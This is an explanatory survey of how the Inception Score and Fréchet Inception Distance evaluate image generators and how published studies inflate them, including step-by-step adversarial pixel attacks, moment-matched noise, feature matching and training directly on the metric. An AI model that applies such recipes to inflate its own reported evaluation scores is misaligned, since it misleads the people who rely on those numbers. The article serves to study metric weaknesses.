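# Gaming the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance

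## How the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance are computed

Researchers use the Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to rate image generators, programs that turn random noise, sometimes with a class label or a line of text, into pictures. To compute either score, a researcher passes the pictures through Inception-v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, and condenses the output into one number. A higher IS or a lower FID is better. IS dates from 2016 and FID from 2017. FID has since become the standard measure for comparing new generators, and Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, call it the "de facto arbiter" of image generation.

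Gaming the Inception Score or the Fréchet Inception Distance means improving the score without a matching improvement in the images, whether on purpose or by accident. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing how the scores are calculated.

### Why generators need scores based on samples

The standard test of a statistical model is its likelihood, the probability it gives to real data held back from training. Many image generators don't provide one. Both scores were first used for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The trained generator maps noise to images but contains no formula for how probable a particular image is, as Barratt and Sharma (2018) point out in *A Note on the Inception Score*. Researchers can sometimes estimate a likelihood indirectly,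 but Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) object in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* that the result depends heavily on assumptions about noise and that single samples can dominate it.

People can judge generated images directly, but their judgments are slow and inconsistent. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to tell generated images from real ones. The results varied with the task design and the workers' motivation. Workers who got feedback on their mistakes became better at spotting flaws, which made the same generator look worse. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) add that fees, interface design and even the date make such studies hard to replicate,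 and that large studies cost too much for a team comparing hundreds of model variants. An automatic score avoids these problems because it needs only a large set of samples and a few minutes of computing.

### Inception-v3: probabilities and features

Inception-v3 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them narrow ("fox squirrel", "container ship", "milk can"). It takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels and, near the end, produces 2,048 maps, each 8 by 8. Averaging each map gives 2,048 numbers, which are the image's features. An affine step (weighted sums plus constants) turns the features into 1,000 class scores, called logits. A final rescaling turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

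IS uses the 1,000 probabilities, while FID uses the 2,048 features from just before the logits. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that these features correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes, because only one affine step separates them from the logits. They also note that training did not push the network to represent anything in a picture that does not help it classify.

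### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues wanted a score that rewards recognisable objects in each image and variety across the whole set. They defined

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

where x is a generated image and y an ImageNet class. The term p(y|x) is the list of 1,000 probabilities that Inception-v3 gives for the image, and p(y) is the average of those lists over all the images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list departs from the other: for each class, multiply p(y|x) by the logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y), then add up. E is the average over images, and the exponential only makes results easier to compare.

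Barratt and Sharma show that the logarithm of IS equals the mutual information between image and class:

ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 1,000 (about 6.91) when 1,000 classes share it equally. H(y) is the entropy of the average list, so it is high when the images cover many classes. H(y|x) is the average entropy of the individual lists, so it is low when the classifier is confident about each image. H(y) − H(y|x) cannot be negative because, on average, seeing an image never adds uncertainty about its class, and it cannot exceed ln 1,000. IS therefore lies between 1 and 1,000.

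Suppose a generator covers all 1,000 classes equally often, and Inception-v3 gives each image a probability of 0.9 for one class and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining 999. Then H(y) = ln 1000 = 6.908. The conditional entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln(0.1/999), or 0.095 + 0.921 = 1.016. The difference is 5.892, and its exponential, the Inception Score, is about 362. Most of the conditional entropy, which lowers the score, comes from the 0.1 spread over the other classes. If that 0.1 all went to a single other class, with all classes still equally frequent overall, the score would be about 722.

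| Generated set | H(y) | H(y\|x) | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal classes, full confidence | 6.908 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 equal classes, 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on one other | 6.908 | 0.325 | 722 |
| 1,000 equal classes, 0.9 on one class and 0.1 spread over the rest | 6.908 | 1.016 | 362 |
| 10 equal classes, full confidence | 2.303 | 0 | 10 |
| Every image's probability spread evenly | 6.908 | 6.908 | 1 |

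Real photographs score far below the maximum. Barratt and Sharma ran 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which the classifier had not been trained on, through three versions of the network and got scores between 63 and 66.

The Inception Score formula does not use real images. It also ignores variety within a class, so a generator that had memorised one clear picture for each of the 1,000 classes could in principle score 1,000.

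### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel and colleagues designed FID to bring real images into the comparison. The user chooses a reference set, usually the training images, and computes the 2,048 features of every image in it and of every generated image. For each set the user then takes the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. FID is the distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with those means and covariances:

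FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Here μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the reference features, μ₂ and Σ₂ are those of the generated features, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The quantity is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) traces the name to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet's 1957 work on distances between probability distributions.

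With a single feature the formula shrinks to

(difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)²

If a reference feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated one has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, the distance between them is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The first term penalizes the shifted mean and the second penalizes too little variety. A standard deviation of 1.2 would be too much variety and would also add 0.04. If the 2,048 features were uncorrelated, FID would be the sum of 2,048 such distances.

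Heusel and colleagues treated the features as Gaussian and kept only their mean and covariance "for practical reasons". The real features are not Gaussian, because they are never negative and about 2% are exactly zero. *What FID Hides* (2026) proves that FID is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and covariance. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same features through a degree-3 polynomial kernel, k(a, b) = (a·b/2048 + 1)³, averaged over pairs of images within and between the two sets.

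### The original evidence that the scores track human judgment

For IS, Salimans and colleagues used images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Mechanical Turk workers saw an even mix of real and generated images and labelled 78.7% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, about a quarter of the way to 50%, so the high-scoring images were harder to tell from photographs.

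However, the workers were not strict judges, since the researchers got more than 95% right on the unfiltered mix. The test also sorted images from a single generator, whereas IS is usually used to rank different generators. To support that use, the paper offered a table in which real images scored highest and collapsed models, which produce only a few kinds of image, scored low. It also reported the team's own opinion that the ranking looked right. A year later, *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2017) concluded that the score mainly tracks diversity, with no reliable evidence that it reflects sample quality.

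Heusel and colleagues tested FID without human raters. They took CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and damaged it in six ways, each at three increasing strengths: Gaussian noise, blur, black rectangles, swirling, salt-and-pepper noise, and replacing 25, 50 or 75% of the portraits with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with every kind of damage, while IS fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. The paper describes FID's results as consistent with human judgment, which is true on the safe assumption that people judge more heavily damaged images to be worse. The experiment did not test the harder task of deciding between two good generators. Bińkowski and colleagues found that IS performed better in their own version of the test, so the contrast between FID and IS was not entirely stable. According to Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, later studies found a reasonable correlation between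 FID and human ratings of fidelity.

### The usual protocol and the cost of small samples

Heusel and colleagues computed the reference statistics from the whole training set and the model's statistics from 50,000 generated images. This is still the norm. For instance, *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) compares 50,000 generated images with all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images.

FID is computed from a large number of samples because with few samples it comes out too high on average. A perfect generator has a true FID of 0, and a distance cannot fall below 0, so every sampling error pushes the result up. With one feature of standard deviation 1 and N generated samples, the squared error of the mean averages 1/N and that of the standard deviation about 1/(2N), so the expected FID is roughly 1.5/N. That is tiny, but the real calculation has 2,048 features and a covariance matrix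 with more than two million distinct entries. *MIND* (2026) notes that with 2,048 samples or fewer, the estimated matrix does not have full rank, meaning that it shows no variation in some directions.

Bińkowski and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the CIFAR-10 training photographs with the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Both come from the same source, so the distance should be close to 0. With 10,000 images, FID was still about 8.1 and falling. KID, which has a simple unbiased estimator, was essentially 0 with 2,000 images.

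Using the same sample size for every generator does not make FID comparisons unbiased, because the bias differs between generators, as Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. To a good approximation, the measured FID equals the true FID plus K/N, where N is the number of samples and K depends on the generator. They trained two GANs of identical design, and which one had the better FID depended on how many samples they used. In the one-feature case, K shrinks as the spread of the generated values shrinks, so small samples penalise a less varied generator less. The bias is still present at 50,000 samples. For LlamaGen GPT-B, a publicly released generator, the estimates in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) imply an upward bias of about 0.7 at 50,000 images and 3.4 at 10,000. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a 2,048-dimensional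 example in which FID computed from 50,000 samples reliably ranks two models in the wrong order.

To correct for finite-sample bias, Chong and Forsyth compute FID at several sample sizes N, fit a straight line to the results against 1/N, and take the line's value at 1/N = 0. Their method has not replaced standard FID, and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still lists finite-sample bias as a known problem in benchmarking.

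Small samples bias IS downward instead, because they make the average class distribution look less even than it is, which lowers H(y). The original procedure computes IS on ten batches of 5,000 images and averages the results. Barratt and Sharma consider 5,000 images too few to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 classes.

### Why figures from different protocols do not compare

Like sample size, the version of the Inception network can change these scores while the generator stays the same. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with two implementations of Inception-v3 and got an IS of 9.7 from one and 10.9 from the other. The two implementations had classification accuracies of 77.2% and 77.7%.

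Resizing or compressing images can change the FID by more than the typical difference between competing methods. Parmar and colleagues shrank a set of real high-resolution portraits to 299 pixels with two common software libraries. The FID between the two versions was about 4.4, because one library smooths an image before shrinking it and the other does not. Saving 256-pixel portraits as JPEG files at quality 75, a change that people can hardly see, produced an FID of 21 against the uncompressed originals. StyleGAN2, a strong GAN of the time, scored about 3 on these portraits, and competing methods typically differed by less than 1.

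Evaluations on ImageNet also differ in how they choose class labels. Some teams draw 50,000 labels at random, while others generate exactly 50 images for each class. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) re-evaluated earlier methods both ways, and every method had a lower FID with 50 images per class. *AlphaFlow* (2025) reports a reduction of up to 10%. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) reports a reduction of about 0.1 points and notes that many papers do not specify which procedure they used.

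FID is noisy even under a fixed protocol. Dufour and colleagues trained several hundred copies of SiT, an ImageNet generator, and found that retraining with a new random seed changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from a fixed network. They advise readers to treat any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. If one paper reports an FID of 2.00 and another reports 1.90, the difference could come from a better generator or only from a different way of drawing labels.

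### Four routes to gaming

Differences of protocol blur comparisons. Gaming goes further and drives the score itself, and there are four ways to do it.

Pixels can be altered after an image has been generated. Because Inception-v3 is differentiable, one can compute which direction of change in each pixel raises the probability of a chosen class. If one shifts all the pixels slightly in that direction, recomputes, and repeats, the network soon assigns near-certainty to a class that no person would see in the picture. An input altered so that a network misjudges it is called an adversarial example. Salimans and colleagues warned that optimising IS directly would produce such images. Simpler edits can also change FID. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches stored as JPEG files, then lightly compressed the generated images, and FID improved from 4.00 to 3.48.

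Selecting samples changes neither the generator nor the pixels. The experimenter generates far more images than the score requires and keeps a subset whose statistics match those of the reference set. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used this method to find out how far FID can fall with hardly any visible change.

ImageNet features can also leak into training unintentionally. Some GANs use a discriminator that starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet classification. The generator then learns to reproduce ImageNet-like details that Inception-v3 also responds to, and part of the fall in FID comes from that overlap.

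The Fréchet distance is differentiable, so a developer can adjust a generator's weights to reduce it, which makes the measurement the goal of training. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) made this practical at scale with a method named FD-loss. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term Fréchet hacking for cases where a generator over-optimises the features it trained on while improving much more slowly in the feature spaces of networks not used in its training.

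## Unrealistic images with a near-perfect Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues warned that optimising the Inception Score (IS) directly would produce adversarial examples, but they offered no experiment to support this. They recommended the score only as a rough guide to models trained on some independent criterion, and a similar quantity worked less well for them as a training objective than IS did as a measure. Two years later, Barratt and Sharma provided experimental evidence with sets of unrealistic images that scored 900 and 986 out of a possible 1,000.

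### Barratt and Sharma's construction

A perfect score needs H(y|x) = 0 (full confidence in every image) and H(y) = ln 1,000 (all classes equally common). Neither condition requires an image to look like anything. Barratt and Sharma's procedure meets both:

1. Choose a target class j, beginning with the first of the 1,000.
2. Draw a starting image x, either from random noise or from an existing generator.
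3. Compute the gradient of p(y=j|x), which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel value on the probability of class j.
4. Replace x with x + ε · sign(gradient). Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, output the result, and go on to the next class. After class 1,000, return to the first.

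Step 4 is the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of making adversarial examples. For a small ε, one step raises the target class's probability by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. An Inception-v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 entries, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel can together have a large effect on the output. Repeating the step pushes the target probability towards 1 and H(y|x) towards 0. Cycling the target through all 1,000 classes makes the average prediction uniform, which brings H(y) to ln 1,000.

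In the first run, Barratt and Sharma started from uniform random noise and took 100 steps with ε = 0.001, so no pixel value could move by more than 0.1 in total. The images still looked like noise but had an Inception Score of 986.10.

For the second run, they started from the output of a Wasserstein GAN, a common GAN variant, that they had trained on CIFAR-10. The resulting images scored about 900, when the best published scores were on the order of 10. They judged that the altered images looked no more natural than the GAN's original output. They support this with samples and did not use human raters, but readers can check it easily because the changes are slight and the originals were crude.

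The two scores put a ceiling on the classifier's remaining uncertainty, because H(y|x) can be at most ln 1,000 − ln IS. Barratt and Sharma also measured H(y|x) for ordinary photographs and for untouched noise, here converted from bits to the natural-log units of the formula:

| Images | Average H(y\|x) |
|---|---|
| Random pixels, unaltered | 4.51 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.23 |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.37 |
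| GAN images after the procedure | at most 0.11 |
| Random pixels after the procedure | at most 0.014 |

An entropy of 0.014 means that Inception-v3 gives the target class a probability of about 99.9%, if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. The network therefore classified the altered noise with far more confidence than it did the real photographs.

### Why the formula rewards images far from the data

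Barratt and Sharma also give an example without a neural network. Let the real data be single numbers from two equally common classes, one normally distributed around −1 and the other around 1, each with variance 2. The best possible classifier then gives a number x the probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)) of belonging to the upper class. At x = 1, the centre of that class, the probability is only 0.73 because the two classes overlap. At x = 10 it is 0.99995, although the real data almost never contain numbers that large.

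With two classes, the highest possible score is 2. The true distribution scores about 1.22. A generator that spreads its output evenly between −100 and 100 scores about 1.97, even though nearly all its samples lie outside the range of the data. The generator with the highest IS sends half its samples to minus infinity and half to plus infinity.

The classifier in this example is perfect, so better training would not help. It classifies each number as if it came from one of the two classes, and its certainty grows with distance from the boundary between them. IS has no term for how likely the number was to occur. Inception-v3 has the same limitation for images, and because it is sensitive to small pixel changes, a slight change to an image can be enough to make its classification confident.

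### Optimised noise and spoiled photographs

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, repeated the attack with a slightly different method and then reversed it. To repeat it, they picked a random target class for each image, started from random pixels, and took 100 steps of gradient descent to make the classifier predict that class. At CIFAR-10's size of 32 by 32 pixels, the resulting noise scored 94.87, compared with 11.54 for the real photographs. At 224 by 224 pixels, the size they used for ImageNet, it scored 136.82.

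The noise scored 136.82 on ImageNet, below the 250.74 that real ImageNet images scored in the same experiment and far below Barratt and Sharma's 986. Drawing classes at random instead of cycling through them cannot explain the gap from 986, because even in a batch of 5,000 images it would lower a perfect score only to about 900. The classifier must have been unsure about many of the images after the 100 steps. Even so, 136.82 would have looked excellent for a generator in 2018.

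For the reverse attack, Alfarra and colleagues altered real photographs to make the classifier less certain. At each of 100 steps, they pushed the image away from whichever class was then most probable, while keeping every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. A limit of 0.005 lowered the score of the ImageNet photographs from 250.74 to 3.08, and a limit of 0.01 lowered it to 2.88. The score of the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 11.54 to 2.50. People cannot see changes of this size, but they brought the scores close to the minimum of 1.

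The reverse attack is not gaming, because nobody gains by lowering their own score. But it shows that a low IS does not necessarily mean something is wrong with the images. The same team also attacked FID in both directions, and found that a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes was harder to fool.

### High scores without gradients

A generator can also get a high IS with realistic images, for instance by producing only one image per class. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that such a model would have a poor FID, because the features of its images would vary far too little.

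Milder forms of this collapse occur in real training runs. Zhou and colleagues trained a GAN with an auxiliary classifier on CIFAR-10 and assessed its variety by measuring the similarity between random pairs of images from the same class. In the worst class the average similarity was 0.61, a sign of obvious collapse, and the model's IS was 7.41. When they cut the weight of the classifier's training signal to a tenth, the similarity fell to 0.35 and the collapse disappeared. The IS also fell, to 7.19, so a researcher who tuned that weight by IS would have kept the collapsed model.

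Zhou and colleagues add that the choice of classifier affects how much collapse IS can miss. If the classifier has the same classes as the data, a generator's score doesn't drop when it makes only one kind of dog. ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, so with Inception-v3 the same generator would show less class variety and score lower on CIFAR-10.

Memorising the training set is another way to game the scores. Lucic and colleagues describe a "memory GAN" that stores the training images and returns them on request, and note that neither IS nor FID would penalise it. Barratt and Sharma treat this as a special case of their procedure, in which the starting images come from the training set and the number of steps is zero.

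For IS, copied training images do better than new photographs of equal quality, because Inception-v3 learned from ImageNet's training set and is more certain about those images. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), the paper that introduced the generator BigGAN, measured the difference in an appendix:

| Image size | IS of training photographs | IS of validation photographs |
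|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 233 | 166 |
| 256 × 256 | 377 | 234 |
| 512 × 512 | 348 | 241 |

The advantage ranges from 40% to 61%. A generator that stored only the training images with the most confident predictions would do better still.

Both failures are easy to check for. In *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018) adapted IS to one-second recordings of spoken digits, using a ten-class audio classifier in place of Inception-v3. Training clips scored 9.18 and test clips 8.01, out of a maximum of 10. They measured the average distance from each of 1,000 generated clips to its nearest neighbour in the set, to detect a generator that repeats one clip per digit. They also measured the distance to the nearest training clip, which is zero for a generator that replays its training data. Their own generators showed neither problem. These checks catch crude copying and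 repetition, but they would miss Barratt and Sharma's altered noise, which is varied and resembles no training image.

Scores can mislead even without collapse or copying. Jung (2017), in *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces*, trained a face generator with three small modules that adjust the noise vector to avoid bad outputs. The faces looked good with the modules on and scored 1.83. Switching the modules off left most faces severely broken but raised the score to 2.58. Real portraits scored 3.29. ImageNet's categories are mainly objects and animals, so portraits are a poor fit for IS, and Barratt and Sharma recommend the standard version only for generators trained on ImageNet. But in 2017 researchers were using it on bedrooms, flowers and celebrity faces.

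### Comparing scores between papers

The published scores for real photographs differ, which is a reason for caution about all the comparisons above. For CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhou and colleagues report 11.24, Jung 11.41 and Alfarra and colleagues 11.54, while one of Barratt and Sharma's implementations gave 9.74. These scores span 1.8 points, but Zhou and colleagues claimed the state of the art on CIFAR-10 with a lead of only 0.04, scoring 8.91 against 8.87 for the nearest competitor.

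The disagreement is larger on ImageNet, where Barratt and Sharma's scores of 63 to 66 for validation photographs are far below BigGAN's 166 to 241. They measured an average entropy H(y|x) of 1.37, which would allow a score of up to 255 if the classes were evenly represented, so the classes in their batches of 5,000 must have been very uneven. The software may have read the images in class order, so that each batch covered only 100 of the 1,000 classes. The way the images are split can affect the score more than the generator does.

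Barratt and Sharma propose computing the average class distribution over the whole set and dropping the exponential, so that the result no longer depends on the batches. They also found that the most widely used code relied on a version of Inception with 1,008 output classes instead of 1,000. Fixing these problems would make scores easier to compare but would not stop the attack, because the same images maximise both IS and its logarithm.

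### Does choosing models by IS have the same effect?

Few researchers would run gradient steps on their images before reporting a score, but many have used IS to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep or which architecture to adopt. Barratt and Sharma argue that this optimises IS indirectly and will also tend to push models towards adversarial examples. They argue that the same could happen across the whole field, because researchers favour methods with high scores, but that this effect would probably become significant only if researchers kept optimising IS for a long time.

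They did not test either prediction. Their experiments show what happens when an optimiser has the classifier's gradient and can change every pixel. Picking the best of 100 trained models applies much less pressure, because it can only choose among images that the generators already produce, and there is no particular reason for a generator trained on a different objective to produce the exact pixel patterns that fool Inception-v3. The filtering test by Salimans and colleagues even suggests the opposite effect, since the samples with the highest scores were harder to tell from photographs. Most of the evidence on long-run selection concerns FID, which replaced IS as the field's main target.

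Selecting models by IS can still favour the wrong one for more ordinary reasons. Donahue and colleagues used the score to decide when to stop training and compared two audio generators. Listeners identified digits from the higher-scoring generator (6.03 against 4.67) more accurately, 66% of the time against 58%. But they rated its sound quality lower (1.9 against 2.3 out of 5) and heard less variety among its speakers. The higher score reflected how recognisable the digits were, which the formula rewards, but not their sound quality or the variety of speakers.

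Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, offer a closer look at whether very high scores have to be adversarial. In a method called classifier guidance, a classifier's gradient steers each step towards the requested class. The samples then come approximately from a distribution proportional to p(x|c) · p(c|x)^w, where c is the class and w the strength of the guidance. This raises IS, and it also looks a lot like an adversarial attack. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, asked whether the gains came only from fooling classifiers. (Tim Salimans had also led the paper that introduced IS.)

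They removed the classifier. Their method runs the diffusion model twice at each step, once with the class label and once without it, and moves the result further in the direction of the difference. No classifier gradient enters the calculation. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, they obtained:

| Guidance strength w | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 7.27 |
| 0.3 | 158 | 2.43 |
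| 1 | 298 | 7.86 |
| 4 | 421 | 21.53 |

A generator can therefore reach an IS of 421 without following any classifier's gradient. This shows that a high score does not require adversarial effects, although classifier guidance may still have produced them. As w rises, individual images become clearer examples of their class, but the set loses variety and the colours become saturated.

FID is best at w = 0.3, where IS is close to the 166 that the BigGAN paper reports for validation photographs of the same size. Beyond that point FID worsens while IS keeps rising, and by w = 4 the IS of the generated images is two and a half times that of real ones. Similarly, in the one-dimensional example, guidance of strength 4 moves the peak of the upper class's distribution from 1 to about 2, away from the other class and towards numbers that are easier to classify but less typical of the data.

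## Noise images with a better FID than photographs

Barratt and Sharma's altered noise would not necessarily get a good FID. Their procedure makes Inception-v3 almost certain about every image, whereas the network is not that certain about every real photograph, so the features of the noise may not resemble those of the reference set. To lower FID, an attacker has to bring the mean and covariance of the features close to those of real photographs. Researchers have done this with noise images in two ways. One exploits the formula, which uses only the means and covariances of the features. The other exploits the network, which can produce nearly the same features for very different images.

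### Different distributions at distance zero

Suppose a feature takes the value +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, the same as for the standard normal distribution N(0,1). The one-feature formula therefore gives a Fréchet distance of 0² + 0² = 0 between the two distributions, even though normal values cluster around 0, which the ±1 feature never takes.

The true 2-Wasserstein distance between them is not zero. Moving every negative number to −1 and every positive number to +1 turns the normal distribution into the other one with the smallest possible average squared move, which is 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40. FID doesn't reflect this difference because its formula is exact only for Gaussians and some related families. For other distributions it gives a lower bound on the squared distance, a result that *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* credits to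 a 1990 paper by Gelbrich.

*Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) uses two features to compare a single round Gaussian of variance σ² with four equally likely clusters centred at (λ, 0), (0, λ), (−λ, 0) and (0, −λ). The spread of the centres adds λ²/2 to the variance in each direction. If each cluster has a variance of σ² − λ²/2, the total remains σ² as the clusters move apart, until each has shrunk to a point. In a similar test in *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024), the Fréchet distance stayed at zero while four clusters separated. A version of FID corrected for sample size had the same flaw.

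These examples would matter little if Inception features were close to Gaussian. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues, 2021) tested each of the 2,048 features on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and every one failed a test of normality at the 1% level. With that many images, such a test rejects normality even when the deviations are trivial, but the histograms in the paper are visibly non-Gaussian.

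Hao Chen states the weakness in general form in *What FID Hides*. Take any measure that depends only on means and covariances and is zero when they agree. For every distribution P that has finite variances and is not a single point, there is a different distribution Q at distance zero from P. The proof has two cases:

- If P is not Gaussian, let Q be the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.
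- If P is Gaussian, replace its variation along each principal direction with an independent choice between plus and minus one standard deviation, as in the ±1 example.

KID is stricter than FID because its degree-3 kernel expands into products of up to three features. It compares the averages of those products and is zero when they all match. The ±1 feature also meets this condition, because its average cube is 0, the same as the normal distribution's. The two distributions first differ in their average fourth power, which is 1 for the ±1 feature and 3 for the normal distribution.

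KID does better on a lopsided feature, such as one that equals 2 with probability 1/5 and −1/2 with probability 4/5. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so its Fréchet distance from N(0,1) is still 0. But its average cube is 1.5, so the one-feature version of KID is 1.5² = 2.25.

### Matching the moments with real pixels

Chen's proposition is about distributions of features and does not guarantee that any set of images produces the matching distribution. A Gaussian, for example, includes negative values, which Inception features never take. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the weakness matters for images.

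Chen used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of 512 noise images, each 64 by 64 pixels, with the sole aim of matching the mean and covariance of the Inception features of 512 ImageNet photographs. The optimised images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while another 512 ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. A repeat with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the optimised images and 76.0 for photographs.

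KID did not distinguish the noise from the held-out photographs either. Its estimates were −0.000052 for the noise and 0.0000086 for the photographs, both practically zero (an unbiased estimate can fall slightly below zero). The features of the two sets did differ, however. ZID, an alternative statistic that Chen proposes, was 17.2 for the noise and 0.86 for the photographs, and higher values mean a larger departure from the reference.

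Quentin Berthet and colleagues used the same weakness in *MIND* to disguise a complete lack of variety. They first proved that a small set of points can reproduce any mean μ and covariance Σ. For each principal direction uᵢ, with variance λᵢ, they place two points at

μ ± √Tr(Σ) · uᵢ

and give each a probability of λᵢ / (2 Tr(Σ)). With 2,048 features, this takes 4,096 points. They then made 4,096 copies of one image and altered each copy so that its features moved towards one of the points. The changes were invisible, but FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, measured against statistics from 50,000 real images.

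FID normally penalises a collapse to identical images heavily. However, the starting FID must have been high because the features did not vary at all, so 11.2% of it could still be a poor score. The proof also gives the points unequal probabilities, whereas ordinary FID counts every image equally.

### How much small samples and fitting contribute

The 58.6 for real photographs is all small-sample bias, since both sets came from ImageNet. Chen's comparisons of CIFAR-10 photographs with other CIFAR-10 photographs show how quickly it shrinks:

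| Photographs in each set | FID | FID × number of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24.3 | 48,600 |
| 2,500 | 19.5 | 48,800 |
| 25,000 | 1.99 | 49,800 |

The last column barely changes, as expected of a bias proportional to 1/N.

The optimised noise avoids much of this error because Chen fitted it to the same 512 photographs that served as the reference. In the one-feature case, two independent samples of N values from a standard normal distribution have a Fréchet distance of about 3/N on average, but a set adjusted to match the first sample's mean and standard deviation has a distance of 0 from it. The adjusted set reproduces that sample's random deviations from the underlying distribution, which new real data cannot do.

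Chen also ran tests on lists of features without making images, and these separate the two effects. In each test, an artificial set of features competed with real held-out features from CIFAR-10:

| Artificial features | Number in each set | FID of artificial features | FID of real features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws from a two-peaked distribution with the real mean and covariance | 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
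| The same distribution | 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Draws from a Gaussian fitted to the reference sample (128 components only) | 2,500 | 1.16 | 2.52 |
| Two-peaked features adjusted to the exact mean and covariance of the reference sample | 2,500 | 0.003 | 19.5 |

The artificial features in the first two rows are not fitted to the particular reference sample, and they only tie with real data. In the third row, the Gaussian is centred on the reference sample's own statistics, so only the new draws add error, and the score is a little under half that of the real features. In the last row, the adjustment removes almost all of the error. The same exact adjustment on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, gave 0.0024 against 25.9.

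Because FID compares only the mean and covariance of the features, images with two-peaked features can score as well as real data. This is already a failure of the score, since those features have the wrong distribution. Fitting the images to one reference sample gives them a better FID than real data. This is possible in practice because the reference set is usually the training set, which every developer has.

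However, the size of the noise images' advantage depends on the small samples. If the pattern in the first table continues, photographs would score about 1 with 50,000 images in each set, so noise could beat them by at most about 1 point. An FID of 24.7 would be poor at that sample size. Chen's pixel experiment does not show that moment-matched noise could beat photographs under the usual protocol.

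### Noise with the features of photographs

Alfarra and colleagues used a simpler objective that ignores the statistics of the set. They paired each noise image with one real photograph xᵣ and looked for pixels that give the same features:

minimise ‖f(x) − f(xᵣ)‖ over x

Here f(x) is the list of 2,048 Inception features. They started from random pixels and took 100 gradient steps, as in their attack on IS. The resulting images looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05 to ImageNet and 9.94 to CIFAR-10.

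Gelbrich's lower bound explains why working on one image at a time is enough. FID cannot exceed the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features. That distance, in turn, cannot exceed the average squared distance between the paired features, because moving each noise image's features to those of its partner is one way to turn the first set into the second. So

FID ≤ average of ‖f(x) − f(xᵣ)‖²

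and every pair that moves closer together lowers the ceiling on FID.

The attack is possible because an image contains far more numbers than its list of Inception features. At 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 colour values, about 73 for each feature, so many different images can share nearly the same features. This compression is a problem because it discards details that people care about, including the difference between a photograph and noise. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, or 1.5 per feature. That may be why the CIFAR-10 noise scored worse, although Alfarra and colleagues do not test this explanation.

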